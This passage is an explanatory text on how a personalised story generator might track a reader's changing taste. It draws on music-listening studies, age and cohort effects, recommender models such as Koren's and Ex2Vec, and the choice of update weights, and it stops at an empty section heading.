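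Teaching can also start with art a person dislikes. In *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories*, people ranked five styles of painting, rated examples of each, did a training exercise in appreciation and rated them again. Their appreciation of the less preferred styles rose. The questions concerned beauty, meaning, style and significance, and a person can come to see the significance of a Cubist portrait without wanting to look at it again.

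### "Not for me" or "not yet"

Ana gives her first ornate story 3 out of 7. In the stock model, that rating measures only a, her enjoyment as a beginner. Whether she will come to prefer ornate prose depends on b and f, which an operator can learn only as she reads more. None of these studies offers a way to predict from a first rating whether she will come to prefer it.

Her next few ratings help, but only to a limited extent. If her enjoyment followed the table above, her ratings would rise by about 0.3 points per story over the first eight. With the noise assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 1 point), a test at the 5 per cent level would detect this rise only about half the time. If the stories also vary as much as the abstract paintings in Leder and colleagues' study, the chance of detection falls to about one in five, and it is still only about 60 per cent after sixteen stories. A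 clear rise would therefore be good evidence for "not yet", but flat ratings after a handful of stories would be weak evidence about Ana's taste.

The operator should check that the reader has given the style a fair try. If she abandons five ornate stories in the first paragraph, she is like the non-eaters who had a teaspoonful of artichoke, and her five low ratings are much weaker evidence than five from somebody who finished the stories. The operator could offer her shorter passages, or prose only slightly more ornate than she is used to. The slightly more ornate prose is worth trying first because Rozin found that people like pepper just below their limit, although nobody has shown that this approach works for prose.

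It would also help to know why she gave the low rating. If she lost track of who was speaking, she may enjoy the style more once she can follow it. If she followed every sentence of the story and found it overwrought, she has less to learn from practice and may be more like the listeners who learned the new scale without growing to love it. A question or two about the story would distinguish these cases better than another star rating.

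Personal traits are a weaker guide. Parents' answers about fussiness helped Caton and colleagues distinguish non-eaters from learners, but none of the traits they measured did so once they excluded the French infants, who were much the youngest. Other readers' histories are more promising. If people who began with ratings like Ana's usually came to like ornate prose, she is more likely to as well, provided the service counts everyone who started, including those who left.

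Until the evidence is clearer, the system can give ornateness a low weight for tonight's story and record that it is unsure about Ana's long-term taste. Offering her an occasional ornate story would reduce that uncertainty, though whether a service should try to cultivate a taste is a separate question. Occasional stories may also be too few for her to acquire the taste. If she reads one a month and still dislikes the style in December, the operator has learned only how she responds at that rate, and more frequent reading might still change her taste.

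## Allowing for a person's age

When Ana has made only a few choices, an operator has little evidence about how quickly her taste changes. Her age might help if taste changes faster at some ages than at others, or tends to change in a particular direction as people get older. Most of the large studies are about music, because streaming services keep listening records for years and often record their users' ages. Their findings differ on whether taste narrows with age, partly because they measure different things.

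### Fifteen years of Last.fm records

*Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) uses Last.fm's records of what people play on platforms such as Spotify to study how listening changes with age. According to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*, the data cover 15 years, more than 40,000 users and over 542 million plays. Listening broadens between adolescence and adulthood, then narrows. It also becomes more individual, with older listeners sharing fewer favourites with the people around them than teenagers do. In *Our favourite songs don't disappear* (2025), Bruce Ferwerda says the change after 40, when listening becomes more nostalgic, surprised him most.

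The Brighter Side of News' *Soundtracks of our lives* gives some of the figures:

| Measure | Younger listeners | Older listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Plays per year | About 2,300 at 19 | Under 600 at 58 |
| Different songs per year | Over 800 at 22 | About half as many in their fifties |
| Diversity score | About 0.31 at 15 | Nearly 0.60 at 40 |

Older people listen to fewer different songs, but they also play much less music. Dividing songs by plays gives roughly 35 different songs per 100 plays around the age of 20 and nearly 70 in the late fifties. This comparison is rough because the ages in the table don't match exactly, but it suggests that older listeners repeat songs less within a year.

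The diversity score measures how evenly people spread their listening among artists and songs, so a listener with a smaller repertoire can have a higher score. Someone who divides her plays equally among 30 artists can score higher than a teenager who samples 200 but gives half his plays to one of them.

The return to old favourites is also only partial. *The Soundtrack of Aging in a Zero-Click Culture* (Dinerstein, 2025) reports that the playlists of listeners over 45 often have two peaks, one for current music and one for music from their youth.

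The Brighter Side of News warns that the ages were not always reliable, the sample drew disproportionately on 2013 and 2014, and older music was under-represented. Alan Said, one of the researchers, says most 65-year-olds don't set out to explore music, but the study's users were aged 10 to 64.

### More new tracks, less variety

Mok, Way and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (2022), followed 100,000 American subscribers from 2016 to 2019, which gave them over 8 billion plays. They grouped people by age at the start and counted a track as a discovery the first time a person played it:

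| Age in 2016 | Different tracks per 100 plays | Days from first play to favourite | Years from release to favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 16 | 230 | 9 |
| 25–34 | 22 | 294 | 11 |
| 35–44 | 26 | 359 | 15 |
| 45–54 | 25 | 411 | 19 |
| 55–64 | 26 | 475 | 24 |

A favourite here is a track among a person's ten most played over four weeks. The last two columns show the time within which 90 per cent of favourites reached that top ten. Younger listeners discovered less music, repeated tracks more and turned new tracks into favourites sooner than older listeners. But their listening was more diverse, especially towards the end of the study.

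To measure diversity, the researchers placed every track on a map with 40 dimensions, where tracks that people often put on the same playlists lie close together. They averaged the positions of everything a person played, then measured how similar each track was to that average, with lower similarity meaning more diverse listening.

On a similar map of stories, a reader can explore a lot without reading diversely, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Ana spends a week reading twenty new detective stories, all in almost the same direction from the centre of the map. Every story is a discovery, but their similarity to her average is close to 1. The next week she rereads a ghost story and a comedy ten times each. She discovers nothing, but if the two stories lie at right angles, their similarity to her average is only 0.71, so her reading is more diverse. In the Spotify data, lifetime discovery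 and diversity had a correlation of only 0.19, so each accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other.

The finding about discovery needs some caution because the record began in 2016. If a woman of 60 played an album she had owned since 1975, every track counted as a discovery. This could explain why the age groups differed for tracks released before 2014 but hardly at all for newer ones. However, older listeners also replaced more of their music from one week to the next, and that measure doesn't depend on what they had heard years earlier.

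Older listeners can also be diverse by the Last.fm measure and specialised by Spotify's. For example, a jazz enthusiast might divide her time equally among fifty pianists, but most of the music she hears would be similar.

Mok and colleagues found that exploration came in phases lasting several weeks and changed around Christmas, particularly among older listeners. Christmas music made up 6.6 per cent of the oldest group's discoveries in December and 2.8 per cent of the youngest group's. If reading is also seasonal, an operator comparing Ana's January with her December could mistake a seasonal change for drift. The operator should also compare one January with the next.

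### The songs of one's youth

The nostalgic peak in the Last.fm data had a precedent in Holbrook and Schindler (1989), in *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes*. They had 108 people rate popular songs from different years and worked out each person's age when each song came out:

song-specific age = year of the song − year of the listener's birth

If Ana was born in 1990, a hit from 2007 has a song-specific age of 17 for her, and one from 1975 has −15. Average liking followed an inverted U that peaked at a song-specific age of 23.5. The curve accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the averages but only 21 per cent in the individual ratings, so it explains much less of any one person's liking for a song.

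Holbrook and Schindler suggested that people may go through a period when they are most sensitive to music, like the critical periods in which some young animals learn. But people in their late teens also play the most music, at least on Last.fm. Repeated exposure at that age could produce the same peak in preference without any special sensitivity.

Later estimates of the peak vary widely. FORRT's *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2013 replication by Hemming with a peak at 17.36 years. Another account of the same replication gives 8.59, which rose to 19.23 after Holbrook and Schindler objected to how Hemming had handled ages with few ratings.

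The estimated peak age also depends on the type of curve fitted. In a 2019 survey, 1,036 American adults rated 34 songs from the charts of 1950 to 2016. A curve with a squared term peaked at age 10 and one with a cubed term at 17.6, while a pair of straight lines met at 16.8. When the researchers fitted the two lines to each person separately, only 13 per cent showed a statistically significant rise and fall. With 34 ratings per person, the test would miss many real peaks, but there is no reason to assume from this result that everyone has one.

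Kopiez, Weigang and colleagues (2021), in *Farewell to Holbrook & Schindler's (1989) "Song-Specific Age"?*, question the idea itself. Their 162 participants each rated 18 excerpts from a collection of 87 German hits. Ratings peaked overall at a song-specific age of 14.16 years, but the curve fit the data poorly. The ratings followed four patterns: high throughout, low throughout, rising over time and falling over time. Kopiez and colleagues argue that these patterns could explain the curves without any lasting influence from songs heard at a particular age.

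For example, suppose young people always prefer newer songs and old people always prefer older ones. The lowest song-specific ages then come only from young people rating songs released long before they were born, and the highest only from old people rating recent songs. Both groups dislike those songs, so average liking is low at both ends and higher in the middle, even though nobody's own liking peaks there.

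Other kinds of evidence still point to adolescence. *Universality of preference behaviors in online music-listener bipartite networks* (2022) found that Chinese streaming users were most responsive to music released when they were about 13. The University of Jyväskylä's *Global study shows why the songs from our teens leave a lasting mark on us* (2025) describes a survey that asked nearly 2,000 people from 84 countries to name a piece with deep personal meaning. Their choices clustered around music from when they were about 17, although younger people often chose music from decades before their birth. But a song can matter to someone because it reminds them of a friend, so the survey is weaker evidence of what they would enjoy in a new song.

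None of these peaks measures how fast taste changes. A woman of 50 may still love the songs she heard at 17 while the rest of her taste changes quickly.

### Age, birth year and calendar year

Kopiez and colleagues found a peak close to the original only among participants over 50, at 22.63. People born before about 1970 may have formed their attachments later, or the peak may move as people grow older. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations, because everyone of a given age was born at about the same time.

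Suppose a service asks two birth cohorts, meaning groups of people born in the same year, to rate ornate prose on a 7-point scale. The average ratings are illustrative:

| Cohort | Measured in 2000 | Measured in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1960 | 4.0 (age 40) | 4.6 (age 60) |
| Born 1980 | 3.4 (age 20) | 4.0 (age 40) |

In the 2020 column, the 60-year-olds like ornate prose 0.6 points more than the 40-year-olds. From that column alone, a researcher can't tell whether liking rises with age or whether people born in 1960 have always liked ornate prose more, perhaps because of what they read at school.

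Liking for ornate prose rose by 0.6 points in both cohorts over twenty years. This doesn't prove that ageing caused the rise, since ornate prose may have become more fashionable with people of all ages. An age effect of 0.03 points a year is enough to explain the whole table. The table fits equally well if age has no effect, liking rises by 0.03 points each calendar year, and each later year of birth lowers it by 0.03 points.

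Age always equals the calendar year minus the year of birth, so adding more cohorts and more years would not remove the ambiguity. If each of the three has a straight-line effect, a researcher can add any amount to the effect of age, subtract the same amount from the effect of calendar year and add it to the effect of birth year without changing any prediction. Separating the three effects requires an outside assumption, for example that nothing relevant changed between 2000 and 2020.

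An operator who only wants to predict how existing readers will change doesn't always need to separate age from fashion. Both explanations imply a rise of 0.03 points a year while the fashion continues, but only the age effect would carry on after it stops. The operator does need to follow the same people, because differences between cohorts would otherwise look like change.

Mok and colleagues followed the same people for four years. The youngest group started out specialised and became more diverse, while listeners over 45 ended up the least diverse. Data from 2016 alone would have been misleading because it would not have shown either change. But Spotify and the music on it also changed in those years, and the study included only people who stayed subscribed and active every month.

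The Last.fm records track the same users over time, but none for more than 15 years. The diversity scores at ages 15 and 40 must therefore come from different people. Holbrook and Schindler, Kopiez and colleagues and the Jyväskylä team all questioned each person only once. Even a study that follows people for decades would have to separate age from experience, because a reader of 50 has usually read more than she had at 20.

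### Starting with age and learning from the person

These studies concern only music, and their findings conflict even there, so they give an operator no reason to predict that Ana's liking for ornate prose will rise or fall as she ages. The operator also shouldn't choose stories for her based on her age. Ferwerda warns that recommendation systems could trap older listeners in "nostalgic loops". If a service offered them only the music of their youth, its listening data would seem to confirm that they preferred it.

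Age could still help predict how much a person's taste will change, in either direction. The operator can estimate this from readers of Ana's age, as long as he includes those who later left. Suppose their measured shifts over a year, calculated like Ana's earlier, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.7 (a variance of 0.49). If noise contributes a variance of 0.4, real change accounts for the remaining 0.09, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 points a year. He should measure the noise separately for each age group, because image rankings were less stable in small children and the elderly, and that noise could be mistaken for rapid change.

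He can then combine the guess with Ana's own result:

estimated change = measured shift × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of real change among readers of her age, and e is the standard error of her own measured shift. The formula assumes that both real changes and errors follow a bell curve. For Ana's shift of 1.4 points, it gives:

| Ratings of each passage, per occasion | Standard error | Estimate if her age group changes little (s = 0.3) | Estimate if it changes a lot (s = 0.8) |
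|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 1.21 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 1.10 | 1.35 |

The guess from Ana's age makes a difference of 0.6 points with one rating per passage, but only 0.25 with sixteen separate judgments, because her own record then gets most of the weight. After several years, the operator can also replace s with an estimate based on how much Ana has changed from year to year. If she changes much faster than other readers her age, he should let her vector move faster too.

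## Choosing a mathematical model of changing taste

Letting Ana's vector move faster doesn't determine where it should go. To predict that, an operator needs a rule for calculating her taste after the next story or the next month from her current taste. The available rules make different psychological assumptions, so they can give different predictions for the same reader. After a month of ornate stories, one rule predicts that Ana will keep her new liking permanently, while another predicts that she will soon return to her earlier taste. Each rule also implies that certain observations won't occur. If they do, the operator can tell that he has chosen the wrong rule.

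### Fixed taste and the random walk

The simplest rule is that taste doesn't change:

taste next month = taste now

All differences between Ana's ratings are then noise. A shift that exceeds the noise threshold and is still there some weeks later would refute this. The rule remains a useful benchmark, because a more elaborate model is of little use unless it predicts Ana's later choices better.

The random walk adds a chance element:

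taste next month = taste now + random step

In a random walk, the steps in Ana's taste average zero and don't depend on one another or on what she reads. This suits a taste that changes for many small, unrelated reasons. The best forecast of her future taste is her current taste, but the uncertainty grows with the square root of time. If real change has a standard deviation of 0.3 points over one year, as in the earlier illustration, the standard deviation should be 0.6 over four years and 0.9 over nine. An operator who followed readers for four years and still found a standard deviation of only 0.3 would have to conclude that their tastes vary around a fixed point.

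Sun, Varshney and Subbian (2011), in *Dynamic Matrix Factorization*, use a more general rule:

taste next month = A × taste now + random step

Here A is a table of numbers that can pull weights back towards zero or let one feature affect another, so a liking for suspense this month could raise the liking for ornateness next month. If A leaves the weights unchanged, the rule becomes the random walk. According to *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015), an early recommender of this type was restricted to the random walk.

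Sun and colleagues tested their method on artificial data for 500 users and 500 items over 20 periods, with only 0.5 per cent of the ratings visible. It followed the users' changing tastes much better than methods that assumed fixed taste or simple drift. However, the researchers generated the data from their own equations, so the test shows only that the method works if people's tastes change as those equations describe.

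### Koren's time-aware recommender

The best-known early model of changing taste came out of a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used over 100 million dated ratings that Netflix customers gave between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. He split each weight in a customer's preference vector into three parts:

weight on a given day = fixed part + slope × time + adjustment for that day

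"Time" is the number of days from the average date of the customer's ratings, raised to the power 0.4 and counted as negative for earlier dates. A rating 32 days after the average date has the value 4, and one 1,024 days after it has the value of only 16. This implies that everyone's taste changes fastest around the middle of their record, which is hard to defend as psychology. Koren chose the power because it gave good predictions. The daily adjustment absorbs passing moods, the influence of one rating on the next, and other household members' use of the account.

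With 200 features, the time-aware model reduced the typical error on later ratings from 0.891 to 0.880 stars. That gain is small, but competitors took almost three years to achieve the 10 per cent improvement on Netflix's own system required for the contest's grand prize. According to a later reprint of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren's methods were central to the winning entry.

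Much of the change Koren found was in how generously people rated, rather than in what they liked. In a simpler model without individual tastes, allowing for gradual drift in each customer's generosity reduced the error by 0.004 stars, and adding daily adjustments reduced it by a further 0.013. Netflix's average rating jumped from about 3.4 to over 3.6 stars in early 2004, and Koren suggests that a change in the labels on the stars may have caused this. A model for Ana should likewise keep her generosity separate from her weights, because otherwise a change in the rating scale could look like a change in her taste.

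Koren's model is hard to refute because it makes a separate adjustment for every day, so it can fit almost any set of past ratings. Only later ratings can test it, and Koren did not try to forecast how a customer's taste would change. He wanted to separate lasting preferences from passing ones, and found that simply giving old ratings less weight made predictions worse.

None of these models includes what a person reads or watches. If a service randomly gave half its readers ornate stories and their taste diverged from that of the other half, the models could record the difference but not explain it.

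### Mere exposure as a pull towards each work

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, wrote equations for three effects known from psychology. Their equation for the mere exposure effect treats a work's features and a person's taste as points in the same space, and each exposure moves the taste a fixed fraction of the way towards the work:

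taste after = taste before + g × (work − taste before)

Suppose g is 0.05, Ana's weight on ornateness is −1, and she reads stories with an ornateness of 1. Each story closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap between her weight and the stories' ornateness. Her weight passes zero at the fourteenth story. After 20 stories, 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of the original gap is left, and her weight is 0.28.

The fraction g probably differs between situations. In an experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each exposure to a picture of an invented product raised its rating by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

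This equation cannot produce satiation. If Ana keeps rereading one story, her liking for it moves steadily towards a fixed value. Her liking falls if it starts above that value, but a break won't restore it, because nothing in the equation changes between exposures.

It also makes a new liking displace an old one. Suppose the system gives plain and ornate prose separate weights, and Ana starts at 1 for plain and 0 for ornate. After 20 purely ornate stories, the weights are 0.36 and 0.64. By these weights, she has lost nearly two-thirds of her liking for plain prose without reading any. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) object in *Ex2Vec* that a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones.

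Exposure to varied works is a good test of the model. In simulations with randomly chosen works, Curmei and colleagues found that preferences gathered around zero, where the person has no strong taste. At 5 per cent a step, less than 1 per cent of Ana's original preference would remain after a hundred stories split evenly between plain and ornate. If she still strongly preferred plain prose after that, either the model would be wrong or g would have to be far smaller.

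### Conditioning and adaptation

Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat behaviour that has had good results and avoid behaviour that has had bad ones. Curmei and colleagues apply the idea to taste by making each change depend on whether a work was better or worse than expected:

surprise = arctan(liking now − average of earlier likings)

taste after = taste before + g × size of surprise × (target − taste before)

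The average gives recent works more weight, and the arctangent limits the effect of very large surprises. After a pleasant surprise, the target is the work itself. After a disappointment, it is the work's opposite, with every feature reversed. (The paper's printed formula for surprise has the subtraction the other way round, which contradicts its own description.)

Suppose Ana's weight on ornateness is −1 and g is 0.1. She expects a liking of 0.9 for a plain story with an ornateness of −0.8, but her actual liking is 0.3. The surprise is −0.54, so her weight moves 5.4 per cent of the way towards an ornateness of 0.8, from −1 to −0.90. If the story had exceeded her expectations by the same amount, her weight would have moved only to −0.99, which is still a slight move away from plain prose. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that disappointments have stronger effects in their model and that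 real users may not behave this way.

In their simulations, a person who keeps receiving the same favourite content likes it more and more until her expectations catch up. A small disappointment then starts a decline that continues until she loses all interest, and later the cycle begins again. They found no reports of such cycles in the psychological literature.

An operator could test the model more directly by having one group read dull stories and another read excellent ones, then giving both groups the same stories. All the stories would be equally ornate. Conditioning predicts that liking for ornate prose will rise in the first group and fall in the second. If liking changed equally in both groups, surprise would not be the cause.

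The third effect, hedonic adaptation, is the return of a person's satisfaction to its usual level after a good or bad event. Curmei and colleagues write it as a pull towards a fixed baseline:

taste after = taste before + g × (baseline − taste before)

Suppose Ana's baseline weight on ornateness is −1 and the reading group has raised her weight to 0.4. If it moves 5 per cent of the remaining distance back to the baseline each week, half the change will be gone after about 14 weeks, whatever she reads. An acquired taste that lasted for years after she left the group would refute this prediction.

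The evidence for adaptation mostly concerns short-term changes in enjoyment. In one experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. This shows that pleasure in a work can fade while a person listens to it, which is quite different from a taste returning to where it was a year ago.

A model can also combine the equations. If exposure moves Ana 4 per cent of the way towards each ornate story and adaptation pulls her back 1 per cent of the way to her baseline, her weight settles at 0.6 with steady reading, where the two effects balance, and the gain fades when she stops. This would fit experiments in which an effect of exposure disappeared within a week, but only if the pull towards her baseline were much stronger.

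Curmei and colleagues tested their equations only in simulations and said they would need checking against real users. The equations also do not distinguish between showing someone a work and that person reading it.

### How Ex2Vec represents one listener and one song

Sguerra and colleagues at Deezer designed Ex2Vec to represent both the rise and the fall in liking. It places listeners and songs on a map with 64 dimensions. The distance between a listener and a song stands for how unfamiliar or difficult the song is to her. Playing the song brings it temporarily closer without moving her taste or any other song:

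distance now = base distance − k × (sum of the effects of past plays)

effect of one play = 1 / √(time since that play + c)

The distance can't go below zero. The constant k sets how much each play matters and partly depends on the listener, while c limits the effect of a play that has only just happened. The square root comes from ACT-R, a computer model of the mind in which people recall things more easily if they have met them often and recently. A second equation turns distance into interest:

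interest = a × distance + b × distance² + constant

The constant includes an adjustment for the listener and one for the song. If a is positive and b is negative, interest peaks at an intermediate distance, because songs too far away are confusing and songs too close are boring. A final step converts interest into the probability that the person listens instead of skipping.

As an illustration, suppose Ana reads a passage once a day, its base distance is 3, k and c are both 1, and time is in days. Let interest be 4 × distance − distance², which peaks at a distance of 2:

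| Moment | Distance | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first reading | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One day after the first | 2.29 | 3.91 |
| One day after the second | 1.72 | 3.92 |
| One day after the third | 1.22 | 3.38 |
| One day after the fourth | 0.77 | 2.48 |
| Thirty days after the fourth | 2.30 | 3.91 |

Her interest rises at first, then falls with daily repetition and recovers with rest. If she had known the passage so well that its base distance was 1, further readings could only have reduced her interest, which matches the decline Deezer found for classic rock. If the base distance had been 6, she would have needed many readings before she started to enjoy it.

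Unusually, the equations also predict that Ana's interest will peak about two weeks after the fourth reading and then fall again, because the distance keeps growing as she forgets the passage. After a year without the passage, her interest is down to about 3.4 and still falling back towards 3. The model would be wrong about forgetting if people's liking for songs they had overplayed recovered during a long break and then stayed high.

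### What the Deezer data showed

Sguerra and colleagues used listening records from August to December 2022 for songs released that August. They first looked at 52,000 users and 13,700 songs, keeping only cases in which a user was exposed to a song 5 to 50 times. They counted a play as a listen if the user heard more than 80 per cent of the song. At the first exposure, users listened about 62 per cent of the time. This share rose and then fell among users exposed to a song 17 times or more, but only fell among those exposed to it 5 to 16 times. Because users again mostly chose their own replays, the groups partly reflect how much they liked the songs.

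To test predictions, the researchers kept 3,600 users and 878 songs with plenty of data, about 1.5 million interactions in all. They removed four songs from each user's training data, used two of them to tune the models and two for the test, and predicted whether the user would listen or skip at each exposure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for listens and for skips, so guessing scores 50 per cent:

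| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ex2Vec | 64.3% |
| Same as the previous exposure | 59.9% |
| SLRC, which learns when people return to each song | 58.2% |
| ACT-R memory strength, standard decay | 57.8% |
| ACT-R memory strength, fitted decay | 57.5% |

The methods ranked in the same order on a second measure, the weighted F1-score. Ex2Vec clearly beat its rivals, though it was still wrong more than a third of the time. The comparison doesn't show that the peak in interest was the reason, because none of the rivals was Ex2Vec without the squared term. Three of them (the two memory scores and the copying rule) also learned nothing about individual listeners or songs. Testing Ex2Vec without the squared term would show how much the peak contributes.

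Sguerra and colleagues point out that Ex2Vec updates its estimate of a listener's interest only for the song she plays, and does not account for what she learns from similar songs. It also leaves out her attention and circumstances. The first limitation is serious when modelling a reader who seldom sees the same story twice.

### Later work at Deezer

*Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 11 million interactions by 40,600 users. Apart from the first encounter, when curiosity probably plays a part, the chance of a listen rose to a peak after about ten plays and then declined.

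It also depended on the time since the song was last played, peaking immediately afterwards and again after about 24 hours. The second peak probably reflects people's daily routines, and Ex2Vec's smooth forgetting can't produce it. If Ana reads only at bedtime, an operator could similarly mistake her routine for a change in taste.

The researchers then gave more weight to a play if users usually listened to, rather than skipped, plays with that number and timing. Compared with simply counting plays, this raised the share of users' future songs that appeared among ten recommendations from 2.39 to 2.47 per cent. The gain is small, but it supports the idea that the fortieth play is less informative about liking than the tenth.

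Memory models normally give no score to songs a listener has never heard, because she has no memory of them. *Beyond the past* (Tran, Sguerra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a model called REACTA. It uses the sound of a new song and the listener's recent listening to estimate how strongly the song would be active in her memory if it behaved like songs she knows. Tran, Sguerra and colleagues trained and tested it on nearly 900 million plays that more than 4 million users had chosen themselves.

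REACTA ranked new songs better than the best earlier memory model, scoring 3.30 per cent against 2.36 per cent on a measure where 100 per cent would be perfect. But in REACTA, more activation always raises a song's score, so the model can represent growing familiarity with a style but not boredom with it.

### Which model to use

Ex2Vec is the best starting point for songs or passages that a person meets repeatedly. It allows liking to rise, fall and recover, and it has been tested on real repeated listening. A story service would have to refit its constants, because people may forget prose at a different rate from music.

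Exposure to a style through many new works is harder to model. Ex2Vec treats each of Ana's plain stories as new, so it can't predict that she will tire of them. The mere exposure equation carries over from story to story, but it can't represent tiring. One solution is to combine Ex2Vec's equations with REACTA's use of similarity, so that every past story reduces the distance to a new one in proportion to their similarity. Twenty recent plain stories with a similarity of 0.9 to the new one would then count as 18 readings of it. The operator could add a small, lasting change in the base distance to allow for an acquired taste. As before, a month's break would help him tell a lasting change from a temporary one. This combination is a proposal, and he should use it only if it predicts readers' later choices better than its simpler parts do.

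For slow change over years, the random walk is the safest choice. Most of what changes Ana's taste over five years will happen outside the service, in books and conversations it has no record of, so a model based on recorded exposures would miss much of the cause. The operator can add Koren's daily adjustments to keep moods out of the long-term estimate. He should give the walk a direction only if her record or those of similar readers show a trend, and add a pull towards a baseline if her changes tend to reverse.

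If he can't decide between models, he can fit each one to readers' choices from January to September and see which best predicts their choices from October to December. He should estimate the step sizes and rates of forgetting from many readers, and use Ana's record mainly to estimate her current taste.

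## Keeping a personalised generator up to date

Whichever model of change an operator chooses, they have to decide how far each new session should move the estimate of Ana's taste. Averaging over many sessions cancels out most of the noise, but the estimate then lags behind when her taste drifts. Using only the last few sessions reduces this lag but leaves more noise in the estimate. If her taste follows a random walk, we can calculate the best compromise exactly, but other models of drift need other rules.

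### How far to move after each session

Suppose Ana rates two plain and two ornate passages in each session. The system calculates the gap between her average ratings as before, ornate minus plain. With a noise variance of 1 per rating, each average has a variance of 0.5, so the gap has a variance of 1. (Differences between the passages would add to this.) The system then updates its estimate of her true gap:

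new estimate = old estimate + w × (measured gap − old estimate)

The update weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the system ignores new ratings, and at 1 it discards all earlier ones.

Let q be the variance of the random step that Ana's taste takes between sessions, r the noise variance of the measured gap, and V the variance of the error left in the estimate after the last update. By the next session her taste has taken another step, so the error variance has grown to V + q. The update keeps a share 1 − w of that error and brings in a share w of the new noise. Multiplying a quantity by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so:

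error variance after the update = (1 − w)² × (V + q) + w² × r

After many sessions the error variance settles at a constant level. Setting it equal to V and solving gives:

V = [(1 − w)² × q + w² × r] / [w × (2 − w)]

The part containing q is the cost of lagging behind Ana, and it becomes very large as w approaches 0. The part containing r is the cost of following her noise, and it grows with w. Their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when:

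w² / (1 − w) = q / r

Engineers call this weight the steady-state Kalman gain, after Rudolf Kalman, who published the method in 1960. It depends only on the ratio of drift to noise. The table gives the best weight for three rates of drift when the noise variance is 1. The last column supposes that Ana's true gap jumps from −1.5 to 1, and counts the sessions until the estimate favours ornate prose, leaving out the effect of noise:

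| Drift variance per session | Best weight | Sessions to follow about half of a change | Sessions until the estimate favours ornate prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.017 | 40 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 (about 0.10) | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 2 | 3 |

If Ana reads every evening, the generator takes a week and a half to adjust to her change in taste with a weight of 0.10, and three days with a weight of 0.27.

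Both weights suit tastes that drift very fast. Over 300 sessions a year, a drift variance of 0.01 per session adds up to 3, a standard deviation of 1.7 points. A drift variance of 0.1 adds up to 30, a standard deviation of 5.5 points, which nobody could sustain for long when the gap runs only from −6 to 6. That rate might describe a few weeks of rapid change, or a reader who opens the generator only a few times a year. The first row uses the earlier illustration, in which real change has a standard deviation of 0.3 points a year. If Ana's taste changes that slowly, one evening should count for less than 2 per cent of the estimate.

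Setting the weight too low or too high can make the typical error about a third larger than it needs to be. If the drift variance is 0.1 and the operator uses a weight of 0.095, the typical error is 0.71 points instead of 0.52. If the drift variance is 0.01 and he uses a weight of 0.27, it's 0.41 instead of 0.31.

A constant weight also assumes evenly spaced sessions. In general, the best weight for the next session is:

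w = (V + drift since the last session) / (V + drift since the last session + r)

If the drift variance is 0.01 and Ana skips 90 evenings, her first session back should get a weight of about 0.50 instead of 0.095, because her taste has kept changing while the system collected no data on it. The weight should also start high for a new reader and fall as the system records more of that reader's sessions.

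### Giving recent choices more weight

A simpler memory keeps only a window of the latest sessions and weights them equally. The best window is about 17 sessions long with a drift variance of 0.01, and five or six with a drift variance of 0.1. The error variance is slightly higher than with gradual forgetting, at 0.111 instead of 0.095 for the slower drift and 0.32 instead of 0.27 for the faster drift. The estimate may also jump when an unusual session drops out of the window.

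Gradual forgetting also works when the system learns from choices instead of ratings. Ordinary training counts a choice from January as much as one from last night. Time-weighted training multiplies each choice's contribution by a number that shrinks with age:

total to maximise = sum of (1 − w)^age × log(probability the model gave to that choice)

Age here means the number of sessions since Ana made the choice. The same multipliers can be used to train a separate score or the generator itself. With a weight of 0.095, the result is about as noisy as an equal average of 20 sessions, and with 0.27, about as noisy as an average of six. That much data may be enough to fit one or two weights in a preference vector, but it is very little for a generator with millions of adjustable numbers.

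Time-weighting also discards old choices that still matter. If Ana asks for ghost stories only in October, last year's ghost stories are about 300 sessions old by the time she wants another, and at a weight of 0.095 they count for almost nothing. This may be partly why Koren's predictions got worse when he simply gave old Netflix ratings less weight. An operator can reduce the problem by keeping a slowly changing estimate of Ana's lasting taste and adding a faster one for recent departures from it.

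Some image generators need no retraining for each user. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a small set of images a person has liked and disliked. A language model that accepts pictures turns the set into lists of numbers describing the person's preferences, and these steer the image generator alongside the written request. The operator could update a user's record by swapping old images for recent ones. But PrefGen's image histories don't include dates, so the operator would have to decide how far back the images should go.

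Most of PrefGen's data came from 50,153 simulated users. Each was a language model assigned about fifty visual attributes to like or dislike, and the procedure included no step for changing these preferences over time. Mo and colleagues also tested the system on 100 sets of images from 38 real people, each set containing five pairs of liked and disliked images. PrefGen's images scored 76.8 points on a classifier the researchers had trained to recognise users' preferences, against 69.4 for the best rival. Fifteen design experts, judging what would suit somebody else, preferred PrefGen's images to those of each rival in more than 63 per cent of comparisons.

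The system takes one of its lists of numbers from the middle layers of the language model. In a test with 300 users, these layers identified the right user about 19 times as often as guessing would. The paper describes the list as encoding stable traits, but "stable" here means that the traits hold across different requests. The experiment doesn't show that they last from one year to the next.

### When more answers make predictions worse

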